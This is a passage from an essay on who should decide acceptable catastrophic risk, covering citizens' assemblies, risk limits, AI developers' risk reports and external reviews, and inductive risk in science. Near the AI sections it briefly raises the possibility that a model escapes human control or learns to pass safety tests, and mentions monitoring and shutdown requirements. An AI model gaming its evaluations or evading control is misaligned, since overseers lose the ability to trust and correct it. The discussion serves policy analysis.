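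The Global Assembly had little influence on the negotiations in Glasgow. No government had commissioned it, so none was obliged to respond. To avoid this problem for AI, a report listed by the Social Science Research Council proposes a role for the public in two official processes, the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

### Ranking the risks of AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, ran a much quicker exercise with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans who matched the population by age, gender, income and region completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". According to the project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the website showed each person a series of paired endings, and they picked the one they preferred from each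 pair. They could also add their own endings. The software ranked all the endings by how often they won.

The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but the five that scored highest all came from participants. The top statement was about the danger of relying on systems that people do not understand. A proposal to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild" scored near the bottom. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, public understanding and governance had the highest average scores, and misuse came fourth. "Advanced AI", which included the fear of AI systems taking over, came sixth. This fits the surveys in which the public cares about extinction but does not rank it first, although a category's average depends a good deal on how its statements are worded.

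The moderators removed some contributions before anyone could vote on them. Most were duplicates, nonsense or abuse, but the moderators also removed statements they "could not action on", for example a participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. Because participants couldn't vote on such statements, the exercise can't show how many would have wanted to stop work on AI. An AI company may have been unlikely to act on that view, but a government could, and Cremer and Kemp criticise the existential-risk field for dismissing this option too early.

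The exercise with OpenAI also involved almost no deliberation. Six of the thousand participants joined a discussion with the company, and the organisers chose them from the first volunteers. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. It replied that over-reliance on AI needed better evaluation and described work already under way, but did not name a policy it would change. A later project had a more tangible result. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, the AI company Anthropic trained a model on a set of principles that about a thousand Americans had helped to write. A company can do this more easily than a government can rewrite its energy policy, because training one trial model does not commit the company to anything.

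### Other ways to involve the public

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and they are not the best method for every purpose.

| Method | What people do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Hear evidence, discuss it and vote | Joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | Answer questions before and after discussing them | Changes in opinion |
| Online opinion mapping | Vote on short statements and add their own | A ranking, or a map of where groups agree |
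| Participatory scenarios | Write stories about the future together | Possible chains of events |
| Widened expert elicitation | Give estimates, read other people's reasons and revise | A range of probabilities |

Like an assembly, a deliberative poll gives participants balanced briefing papers, small-group discussions and time with experts. They don't have to agree on a text, and they answer the final questionnaire privately, which reduces the pressure to go along with the group. In November 2025 Stanford researchers ran one on AI with 503 people from the United States and India, using a partly automated online platform. Academics and non-profits, including the Collective Intelligence Project, checked the briefing materials for balance. The drawback is that the organisers write the questions, so a poll of this kind could not have produced any of the five winning statements in the 2023 exercise.

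Opinion mapping is cheap and works well with large numbers of people. Some versions, such as the Polis software, group people who vote alike and then identify statements that are popular in every group. But participants can vote on statements without hearing any reasons for or against them.

Beard and colleagues used a method called ParEvo in a scenario exercise for Cambridge's existential-risk community. Each participant adds a paragraph to a story of their choice, and in the next round the others decide which versions to continue. A story ends if nobody extends it. The method could help researchers notice a chain of failures they had overlooked, but a story's popularity doesn't indicate how probable it is.

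In expert elicitation, specialists give probabilities privately, see one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. Adding untrained people to the panel and averaging everyone's numbers looks unwise, because the public sample did poorly in the forecasting tournament on existential risk. Non-specialists could instead contribute what they know from their own work. A laboratory cleaner or technician may know better than a professor how often tired staff skip a safety check, and any estimate of the chance of a leak should include that rate.

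### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

None of these methods includes the people who would live with the consequences a century from now. In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others have developed Future Design, in which some participants take the role of a later generation.

In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues used a laboratory game to test whether having someone speak for future generations changes a group's decisions. Groups of three chose between two payments, the larger of which reduced the amounts available to later groups. In some groups, one member was assigned to speak for those later groups. Groups chose the smaller, sustainable payment 28% of the time without such a member and 60% of the time with one. Officials in the town of Yahaba have also used the approach, asking some residents to discuss local policy as if they were living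 in 2060.

The effect is large for such a simple change, but the game was much easier than a real decision because the stakes were small and everyone could see which choice would help the people who came later. In a debate about advanced AI, participants asked to speak for people living in 2100 would have to think about the future, but they could still disagree about what those people need. One might argue against building the AI, while another might want the medicines it could discover.

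Organisers would also have to decide how many seats to give to representatives of future generations. If seats were proportional to numbers, Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth would leave the eight billion people alive today with less than one seat in a million. Such an assembly would in effect adopt strong longtermism. If organisers instead asked one or two people at each table to represent future generations, and let everyone vote as themselves at the end, future generations' interests would be heard without deciding the result in advance.

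### Facts that are dangerous to publish

The British assembly streamed every presentation live and put the transcripts online. That openness lets outsiders check for bias, but it would be reckless in a session on how to make a virus spread more easily. Bostrom calls this an "information hazard", meaning true information that could do harm if it became known.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that the unprecedented system of secrecy the United States built around nuclear weapons did much to stop them spreading, and they say it weakened democratic control of the military. Organisers who are allowed to withhold evidence on security grounds can also use that power to hide evidence that is merely inconvenient.

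The Collective Intelligence Project faced a smaller version of the problem when it asked AI companies to show that they enforce their rules against misuse. It accepted that some details would help people evade the rules, and suggested that companies publish overall statistics and bring in outside experts. An assembly could similarly have two reviewers with opposing views on the policy read the withheld material and tell members whether it would change the argument. Members would rarely need more than that. To decide whether a laboratory should run an experiment, they need to know what could go wrong, how often similar laboratories have had accidents, and what the work might achieve, but not the genetic sequence.

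### An assembly on dangerous virus research

Suppose a British parliamentary committee wanted the public's judgement on experiments that make viruses more infectious or more deadly. It could ask whether the government should ban this research, license it or fund it, and on what conditions. A ban would be an option from the first day, so nobody moderating the discussion could later exclude it.

At the climate assembly's response rate, 35,000 letters would bring about 2,000 volunteers. A lottery with quotas would select 128 of them and divide them between two halls, each with eight tables of eight. Both halls would consider the same question, but a separate panel would choose each hall's witnesses. If the halls reached similar conclusions, the choice of witnesses probably would not have determined the result. With only 64 voters in each hall, a difference of less than about 17 percentage points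 could easily be chance, so the test would detect only a strong effect.

Members would meet for about 60 hours over four weekends, roughly as long as each member of the climate assembly did. They would hear the evidence on the first weekend and question the witnesses on the second. On the third, two people at each table, 32 in all, would speak for the Britain of 2075. On the fourth, everyone would vote as themselves, by secret ballot. At the climate assembly's cost per member, the bill would be about £660,000 in 2020 prices, plus the expense of a second set of witnesses.

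Witnesses at a citizens' assembly should admit how little they know about the chance of a disaster, since the two estimates for influenza research that Beard, Rowe and Fox compared are far apart. The assembly's members could not settle that dispute and should not be asked to vote on a number. They could decide what a laboratory should have to prove before it starts work, who should inspect it, and whether the possible vaccines are worth any such risk.

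Before sending the invitations, the committee would publish a promise it could keep, perhaps to answer every recommendation within six months and give a reason for each one it rejected. Members would then return for a day to grade the committee's reply, as the French members did. Members would also need to hear from diplomats and scientists abroad, because a British ban would not stop a laboratory in another country from running the same experiment.

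## Who should decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable?

A citizens' assembly could tell a government which virus experiments it would allow. Its members would depend on experts for the facts, but might disagree with them about what is safe enough. Supporters of technocracy, decision-making by experts who are not directly accountable to voters, think the experts should usually prevail because the public misjudges risk. Opponents reply that knowing the size of a danger doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on other people.

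### The case for experts

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued for more expert control in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). One example was a case he had heard as a judge, over a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for children to safely eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. The dispute was over spending another $9.3 million to raise this to 245 days, although no children were eating the soil because the site was a swamp. Breyer thought public alarm and badly drafted laws encouraged such waste. He wanted a small group of senior civil servants, protected from political pressure, to set priorities across government agencies.

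The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, argues that people who fear an outcome give too little weight to its probability. In an experiment he cites, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. A government that followed such preferences would spend far too much on preventing frightening but unlikely outcomes. It might also neglect dangers that nobody can picture, including many that existential-risk researchers study.

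Independent central banks are a popular example of successful technocracy. In the forum debate about Cremer and Kemp's paper, John Halstead asked Cremer whether she considered them legitimate, since they seem undemocratic but also seem to produce better results. Politicians have an incentive to cut interest rates before an election, and an independent central bank can resist that pressure. But in Britain the elected government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it, so the experts have a great deal of power over how to reach the goal but much less over what the goal is.

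### Risk as a question of consent

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues questioned the idea of an acceptable level of risk in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They argued that people accept options, each with risks, costs and benefits. Someone might reasonably accept a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in surgery that could save their life, but refuse a much smaller risk from a factory that did nothing for them. An expert can estimate both risks, but the estimates alone don't determine which to accept.

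Slovic also found that some apparent mistakes were differences in values. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he reported that members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. The lay respondents expected few deaths from nuclear power in an ordinary year, but also cared about whether an accident could be catastrophic, whether people had chosen to run the risk, and whether anyone understood it. These concerns are sensible, especially for a danger that could kill everyone.

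The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette made consent central in *Risk and Rationality* (1991), arguing that the fairness of a risk depends partly on who benefits from it and whether the people exposed to it have agreed. This explains why a mountaineer can take risks that an employer may not impose on a clerk. Requiring consent can't mean giving everyone a veto, because one objector among 8.2 billion people could then stop any project, including a vaccine programme. For risks that everyone shares, consent has to mean agreement through a fair procedure, and people can disagree about which procedures are fair.

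Sunstein's work and Slovic's are easier to reconcile than they may seem. Paying almost as much to avoid a 1% chance of harm as a 99% chance is probably a mistake, and experts are right to point it out. But they have no special authority over whether involuntary or catastrophic deaths should be given extra weight, because that is a moral choice.

### Halstead and Manheim on majorities

Halstead's main objection to Cremer and Kemp was that majorities have often been badly wrong about morality. A few hundred years ago, most people had abhorrent views about women, animals and people of other races. He asked whether reformers such as Benjamin Lay, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill should have kept quiet because they were in the minority. Cremer and Kemp's proposal would not have silenced them, since it restricts the power to act on an unpopular view and leaves people free to argue for it. Many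 of those majorities also denied the vote to the people they mistreated, so the history supports a wider franchise at least as well as it supports rule by an enlightened few.

Halstead also expected that a global assembly would cut funding for work on AI, engineered viruses and nuclear war. The typical citizen of the world, he wrote, is strongly religious, probably nationalist, and unwilling to pay high carbon taxes. Another reader replied that Halstead had offered only intuition, and saw no reason why religious people should rank these dangers differently. Halstead's prediction is plausible, since Americans in one survey ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight issues, but those respondents had not heard any evidence or discussed the subject.

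Halstead makes a more general version of this argument in his academic work, where he defends a principle called High Stakes Instrumentalism. It says that a society should use an undemocratic procedure if this would avoid a grave error that every available democratic procedure would make. He argues that nearly all theorists of democracy are committed to this principle, because they don't think a majority may violate people's basic rights. He also argues that every existing democracy routinely makes grave errors in most areas of policy.

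This principle applies only if the undemocratic procedure would avoid the error. Halstead does not defend that claim in the paper, and it is the hardest part of the argument to establish for catastrophic risk. Specialists and skilled forecasters did much better than the public in the existential-risk tournament, but they also shared large mistakes. Someone who wants experts to overrule voters about a new technology needs evidence that those experts judge that technology well.

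Halstead suggested that Cremer and Kemp's criticisms also applied to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors are disproportionately white, highly educated Western men. David Manheim, another participant in the forum debate, replied that the panel is interdisciplinary, represents people from around the world and works by consensus. He argued that democracy comes in degrees and doesn't require everyone to vote on everything. Halstead conceded that the case was less clear-cut than he had suggested, but pointed out that Cremer and Kemp's own definition requires equal decision-making power and a way of combining preferences.

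Halstead was right about the definition. The members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are governments, not all of them elected, and Tuvalu's has the same formal say as India's. But the panel is still a useful example, because it assesses the evidence and leaves the decision about how much warming is acceptable to governments, which negotiated the Paris Agreement's temperature goals separately. Since climate scientists don't make that decision, it matters less that they are unlike the general public.

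### Private money and public risk

Halstead has used the same principle to defend large donors. If Bill Gates handed his vaccine budget to American voters, Halstead argues, some of it would go to farm subsidies and wars, and more people would die of preventable diseases. The argument doesn't apply to a billionaire who pays for a concert hall. A reader suggested a compromise in which the law would require a foundation to spend on a cause such as global health but let the public choose the projects.

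Manheim agreed with Halstead that democratic control would be a poor way to distribute grants, but the case for public control depends on what the money pays for. A donor doesn't need American voters' permission to give a child a vaccine. But a donor who pays for an experiment that could start a pandemic endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and they have a much stronger claim to be consulted.

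Paying for advice to governments falls somewhere between these cases. Cremer and Kemp note that Open Philanthropy spent $55 million to help create the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. One forum reader, who had spent years dealing with congressional staff, thought such advice mostly displaces advice from other experts and does little to reduce the public's influence. If that is right, the main danger is that experts funded by one donor will displace other experts.

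### Existing limits and why they don't scale

Regulators have put numbers on acceptable risk for decades. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that living near a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a person's risk of dying in an accident. Americans then had roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of accidental death each year, so the goal allows an added risk of about 5 in 10 million a year. The commission set a similar goal for cancer.

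Britain's "tolerability of risk" framework came out of the long public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station. The inspector, Frank Layfield, concluded in 1987 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and asked the Health and Safety Executive to publish guidance. Under its framework, a yearly risk of death is intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable". Between these levels, the operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

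These limits apply to each individual. The table shows what would follow if one event threatened all 8.2 billion people at the same rate.

| Yearly chance | Present use | Expected deaths a year | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | British upper limit for the public | 820,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | British "broadly acceptable" level | 8,200 | 0.01% |
| 5 in 10 million | US goal for accidental deaths near a reactor | 4,100 | 0.005% |

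If thousands of separate accidents gave each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, they would kill about 8,200 people annually, and governments could learn from the early ones. An extinction event with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year has the same expected number of deaths, but it would probably not happen for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody would be left afterwards to correct the mistake.

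British regulators already use stricter standards for accidents that kill many people. Their guidance treats a single industrial accident that could kill 50 or more as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000, which for 50 deaths is 0.01 expected deaths a year (50 ÷ 5,000). Keeping that figure constant for an accident that killed 8.2 billion people would give a limit of about 1 in 820 billion a year. The regulators never intended this extrapolation, and no engineer could show that a new technology met that limit.

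Whether the limit should become stricter as more people are exposed is a moral question, which a safety engineer can't settle by improving the risk estimate. A contractualist who compares individual objections might say that the same limit should apply, because each person faces the same one-in-a-million chance however many others are exposed. Someone who adds up deaths would demand a much lower limit, and someone who also counts future generations would demand one lower still.

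### Kent and the collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was due to open at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In 1999, before it opened, some people feared that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself and eventually consume the Earth. The laboratory asked four physicists to assess the danger, including Wit Busza, who led an experiment planned for the collider. A second group, at the European laboratory CERN, did its own assessment.

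Both groups had strong theoretical reasons to think a disaster impossible, but they also looked for evidence that did not depend on theory. High-energy cosmic rays have been colliding with matter in space for billions of years. If such collisions could easily make a dangerous strangelet, the Moon would probably no longer exist and astronomers would see more exploding stars. From this evidence, the CERN group calculated that the collider's chance of destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million. Some commentators found this bound reassuring enough by itself.

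The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). With a world population of six billion, the bound allowed for as many as 120 expected deaths:

6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10⁻⁸ = 120

The Brookhaven group's most cautious bound allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths. Kent compared such bounds with the standards that governments apply to radiation. He found that, even if future lives were given no value, consistency with those standards would require a yearly risk of catastrophe no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵, or about one expected death every 170,000 years. He thought there was a respectable case for a limit many orders of magnitude lower.

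The figure of 120 expected deaths is an upper bound from one kind of evidence, and theoretical arguments made the real risk look far smaller. Kent objected that physicists had treated a small probability as obviously acceptable without multiplying it by the number of people at risk. He proposed agreeing on a limit for acceptable risk before anyone analysed a particular experiment, and including experts with no stake in the experiment. This is good advice, because scientists who calculate the risk first may be tempted to choose a limit that their experiment can meet.

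Biologists set their own limits in 1975, at a conference on genetic engineering in Asilomar, California. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes how they voluntarily paused some experiments before anyone was harmed, then matched the strictness of laboratory containment to the estimated danger. Their recommendations became the basis for regulation in the United States and elsewhere. But the meeting had about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and its agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The scientists were well qualified to decide how to contain a microbe, but less qualified to decide on society's behalf what the research should be for.

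### AI companies set their own thresholds

AI law has no equivalent of Britain's 1 in 10,000 limit. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. That number of casualties is close to the British threshold for a major industrial accident, but the law sets no maximum probability. It requires the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use. The European Union's code of practice for advanced models also leaves companies to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

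The companies' thresholds are mostly based on what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or automate AI research. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or carry out a new assessment. Capabilities are easier to test than the probability of a catastrophe, but the public can't learn from these thresholds how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

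Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much the developer decides. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, then assessed its own models. The report's main claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and it includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, the company's own model. Anthropic raised its rating for the danger from misaligned models (those whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

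Outside experts have begun to check such claims. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They had less confidence in the safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, and did neither.

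A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher.

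The public can't easily check who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern if faster progress is dangerous, but the removal means that citizens have to trust the company and a reviewer to which the company gave access.

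Access has improved. In a Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026) described an arrangement announced on 15 October that gives six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors inside nuclear plants, but they work for the government, and the commission can order a reactor to shut down, whereas METR can only publish its criticism.

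Anthropic can also change its commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company's latest safety policy dropped a promise to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk, even if competitors kept going. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly safety measures the company had taken, including strong protections against biological misuse and support for SB 53. He argues that a responsible company at the front of the field can raise standards for everyone.

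That argument may be right about the effect on competitors, but it doesn't give the company anyone's consent. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) asks whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because you expect to do it more safely than your rivals. He isn't sure, but he thinks anyone who takes on this responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

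### A public condition for superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would take this decision away from AI companies. It calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost all mental tasks until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians from the left and right.

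Under the two conditions for lifting the ban, scientists judge whether developers can control the technology, and the public judges whether it wants the technology on those terms. Either group can keep the ban in place, so the public could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. A strict technocrat would object to that public veto, while Shrader-Frechette's argument about consent supports it.

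According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the institute's polling found 64% agreement with its position and 5% support for the status quo. The margin is large, but the institute was campaigning for the ban, and people answer polls without deliberating together. The statement doesn't define "strong" or specify how to measure support. A government would have to decide whether a 55% vote was enough, whether a later vote could reverse it, and which countries' citizens counted.

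### People who bear the risk without a vote

The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If American voters approved a technology that could cause human extinction, the other 96% would face the danger without having been asked. Halstead raised this problem himself when he defended philanthropy. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, many ordinary decisions by national governments are undemocratic too.

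International law offers a weak precedent for giving people abroad a say. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government must notify and consult its neighbours about a project, such as a nuclear power station, that is likely to cause significant environmental harm across a border. The neighbours can object but can't veto the project. Consultation might be enough for a power station whose worst accident would affect a region, but it seems too little for a risk of extinction, because people abroad would have as much to lose as the voters who approved it.

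Future generations can't be consulted. The forum critic Hudson complained that Cremer and Kemp never mentioned how difficult it is to include future people in a democratic process. The omission matters because living voters could approve a technology that extended their own lives and left their descendants with the danger. Experts wouldn't necessarily protect those descendants either, since they are also alive now and may profit from the technology.

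Constitutions offer a partial answer. They already stop majorities from violating certain rights, and they could also forbid governments from approving any project whose risk of causing extinction exceeds a fixed limit, whatever its benefits to present voters. This would protect people abroad and people not yet born without anyone having to guess how they would vote. But living people would still set the limit, and they could choose one that suited themselves.

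### The public sets the limit and experts test it

Letting the public choose the limit and experts do the testing would answer much of Breyer's complaint and much of Shrader-Frechette's. The table shows how far existing and proposed arrangements separate these two jobs.

| Activity | Who sets the limit | Who tests compliance | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear power | A public regulator, after a public inquiry | The regulator, using the operator's safety case | The regulator |
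| The Brookhaven collider | Nobody in advance | Physicists chosen by the laboratory | The laboratory and its government funder |
| Anthropic's models | The company | The company, with reviews by METR | Mainly the company |
| Superintelligence under the 2025 statement | The public and scientists | Not specified | Governments, through a ban |

Nuclear power comes closest to a working model, but its regulators have advantages that AI regulators lack. Engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, which they can use to estimate the chance of reactor core damage. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature for AI. Companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control,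 and a model may have learned in training to do well on the tests they use.

In the forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, these are yearly risks of about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,600. Britain's upper limit for the public is 1 in 10,000, so whether AI exceeded it would depend on which group the regulator believed. Both estimates are far above the "broadly acceptable" level.

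Citizens who set a limit on catastrophic risk would also have to decide who must prove whether a system meets it. If a developer has to show that the risk is below 1 in a million a year, it probably can't, and the limit becomes a moratorium. If a regulator has to show that the risk is higher than that, it probably can't either, so the limit has no effect. This choice could matter more than the number, and it depends on how people compare the harm from building a dangerous system with the harm from delaying a useful one.

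A legislature could avoid some of this difficulty by turning the overall limit into requirements that inspectors can test, as nuclear regulators do. It might require that a monitoring system catch a given share of planted misbehaviour, that a second team be able to shut a model down within minutes, or that training stop when a model passes a specified test of dangerous abilities. Experts would have to explain how much protection each requirement was likely to give, and admit where they didn't know. The inspectors would need the power to halt a project, and they couldn't work for the company they were inspecting.

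## Can research on catastrophic risk be free of values?

If the public sets a limit on risk and experts test whether a technology meets it, the experts should do so without relying on their own moral views. Cremer and Kemp doubt that they can do this completely, writing that risk analysis will always be "at least partly subjective and value-laden". But they also want researchers to separate it from ethics "where possible". The two positions are compatible if the values left in the science are few, or so widely shared that they rarely change the result.

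The opposing position is the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis. The ideal still allows researchers to use their values in other parts of their work.

| Where values can enter | Example | Does the ideal allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Studying engineered pandemics instead of volcanoes | Yes |
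| Definitions | Counting a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe | Yes, if the researcher says so |
| Acceptance of evidence | Concluding that an experiment poses a negligible danger | No |
| Advice | Recommending a ban on the experiment | Yes, as a separate step after the findings |

Nobody can define risk without referring to values. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard definition by Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, in which risk combines how uncertain an activity's consequences are with how severe they are for something humans value. Even a forecast of deaths matters only because people value lives. Almost everyone does, whereas far fewer people value technological maturity. In the 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp write that defining existential risk by a loss of value "invariably ties the field to a particular group's value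 system". This claim is too strong, because a definition can refer to a value that nearly every group accepts.

Definitions cause similar trouble in AI research. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) examines "artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. Someone who defines it by paid work leaves out raising children, and could announce its arrival years before someone who includes parenting. The paper argues that social and political values *should* influence the definition, because it could have large effects on society.

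### The argument from inductive risk

The philosophical dispute is mainly about whether scientists need values to judge evidence. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that they make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. He set aside examples such as the choice of topic, because a critic could say that those choices come before the science begins. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

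Suppose a safety panel has to call a hazard either negligible or serious, and the probability that the hazard is real is *p*. If the panel calls a real hazard negligible, the cost is *M* (a missed hazard). If it calls an imaginary hazard serious, the cost is *F* (a false alarm). Calling the hazard negligible therefore has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and calling it serious has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The panel should call it negligible only if:

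*p* × *M* < (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* < *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If missing a real hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treating a hazard as serious is a probability of 1 ÷ 1,001, or just under 0.1%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. A hazard with a 1% chance of being real therefore counts as serious at the first ratio but not at the second, even though the evidence is the same.

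The ratio can depend on one's moral theory. Suppose the hazard is human extinction, and a false alarm would delay a medicine, causing 8.2 million deaths. Someone who counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today gets a ratio of 1,000. Someone who also counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth gets a ratio of about 1.2 billion. If the probability of extinction is one in a million, a panel that counts only present lives would call the hazard negligible, while one that also counts future lives would call it serious. Readers who saw only the verdicts could not tell that the panels agreed on the science.

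Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and developed it in a 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. She showed that inductive risk arises long before scientists reach a final conclusion. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas (2007) describes a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which researchers gave rats one of three doses or none for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer.

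A pathologist studying whether dioxin causes cancer has to classify even doubtful slides as healthy or cancerous. Classifying too many of them as healthy makes dioxin look safer and leads to weaker regulation, while classifying too many as cancerous leads to needless regulation. An industry-sponsored review of the slides helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. The pathologist's classifications therefore have moral consequences, even though most people would call them raw data.

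Douglas argues that values may help decide how much evidence a claim needs, but may never replace evidence. A scientist who ignored an obvious tumour because a ban would be expensive would break this rule.

She also rejects leaving such judgements to an outside ethicist, who often wouldn't know where errors might occur. Before the first atomic test, few people outside Los Alamos could have imagined that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Hans Bethe calculated that the chance was infinitesimal. Rudner had wondered how high a probability of safety the bomb's designers required, and whether they had consciously considered the question. Bethe could use physics to calculate the probability, but not to decide how small it had to be.

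AI researchers face the same kind of choice when they interpret tests of their models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a competition in which models did poorly at predicting people's life outcomes. If researchers wrongly conclude that these outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to target help better. The opposite mistake may lead governments to waste money on algorithms that harm the people they should help.

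### A high bar or a low one

Inductive risk doesn't automatically favour alarm. Beard and colleagues begin their review of existential-risk estimates with the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with lower stakes. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The two rules are compatible, although they seem opposed, because Sagan's applies to announcing a catastrophe and Price's to dismissing one. A 5% chance of extinction is much too high to ignore, even though it doesn't come close to justifying an announcement that humanity is doomed.

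Price was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm. He compared the journal's attitude with that of NASA's managers in 1986, who launched the shuttle *Challenger* after engineers had warned them about its seals, and seven people died. The managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later consulted estimated it at about 1 in 100. Price thinks even experts must meet an exceedingly high standard of proof if they want to set aside the risk of extinction from AI.

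His slogan covers only the harm from missing a hazard, but the threshold also depends on the harm from a false alarm. *Nature*'s editors believed that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms, which would make false alarms more harmful. *Gatekeeping* (2026), which applies the "low bar" principle to research on cold fusion, points out that missing something good can also do harm. A long halt to AI research, for example, might delay cures for diseases. These harms raise the threshold, though they would have to be enormous to justify ignoring a 5% chance of extinction.

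### Probabilities instead of verdicts

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgements, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The probability that it is safe could be high enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but too low to vaccinate children. The vet and the doctor could each apply their own threshold to the same probability, whereas a single verdict wouldn't suit both.

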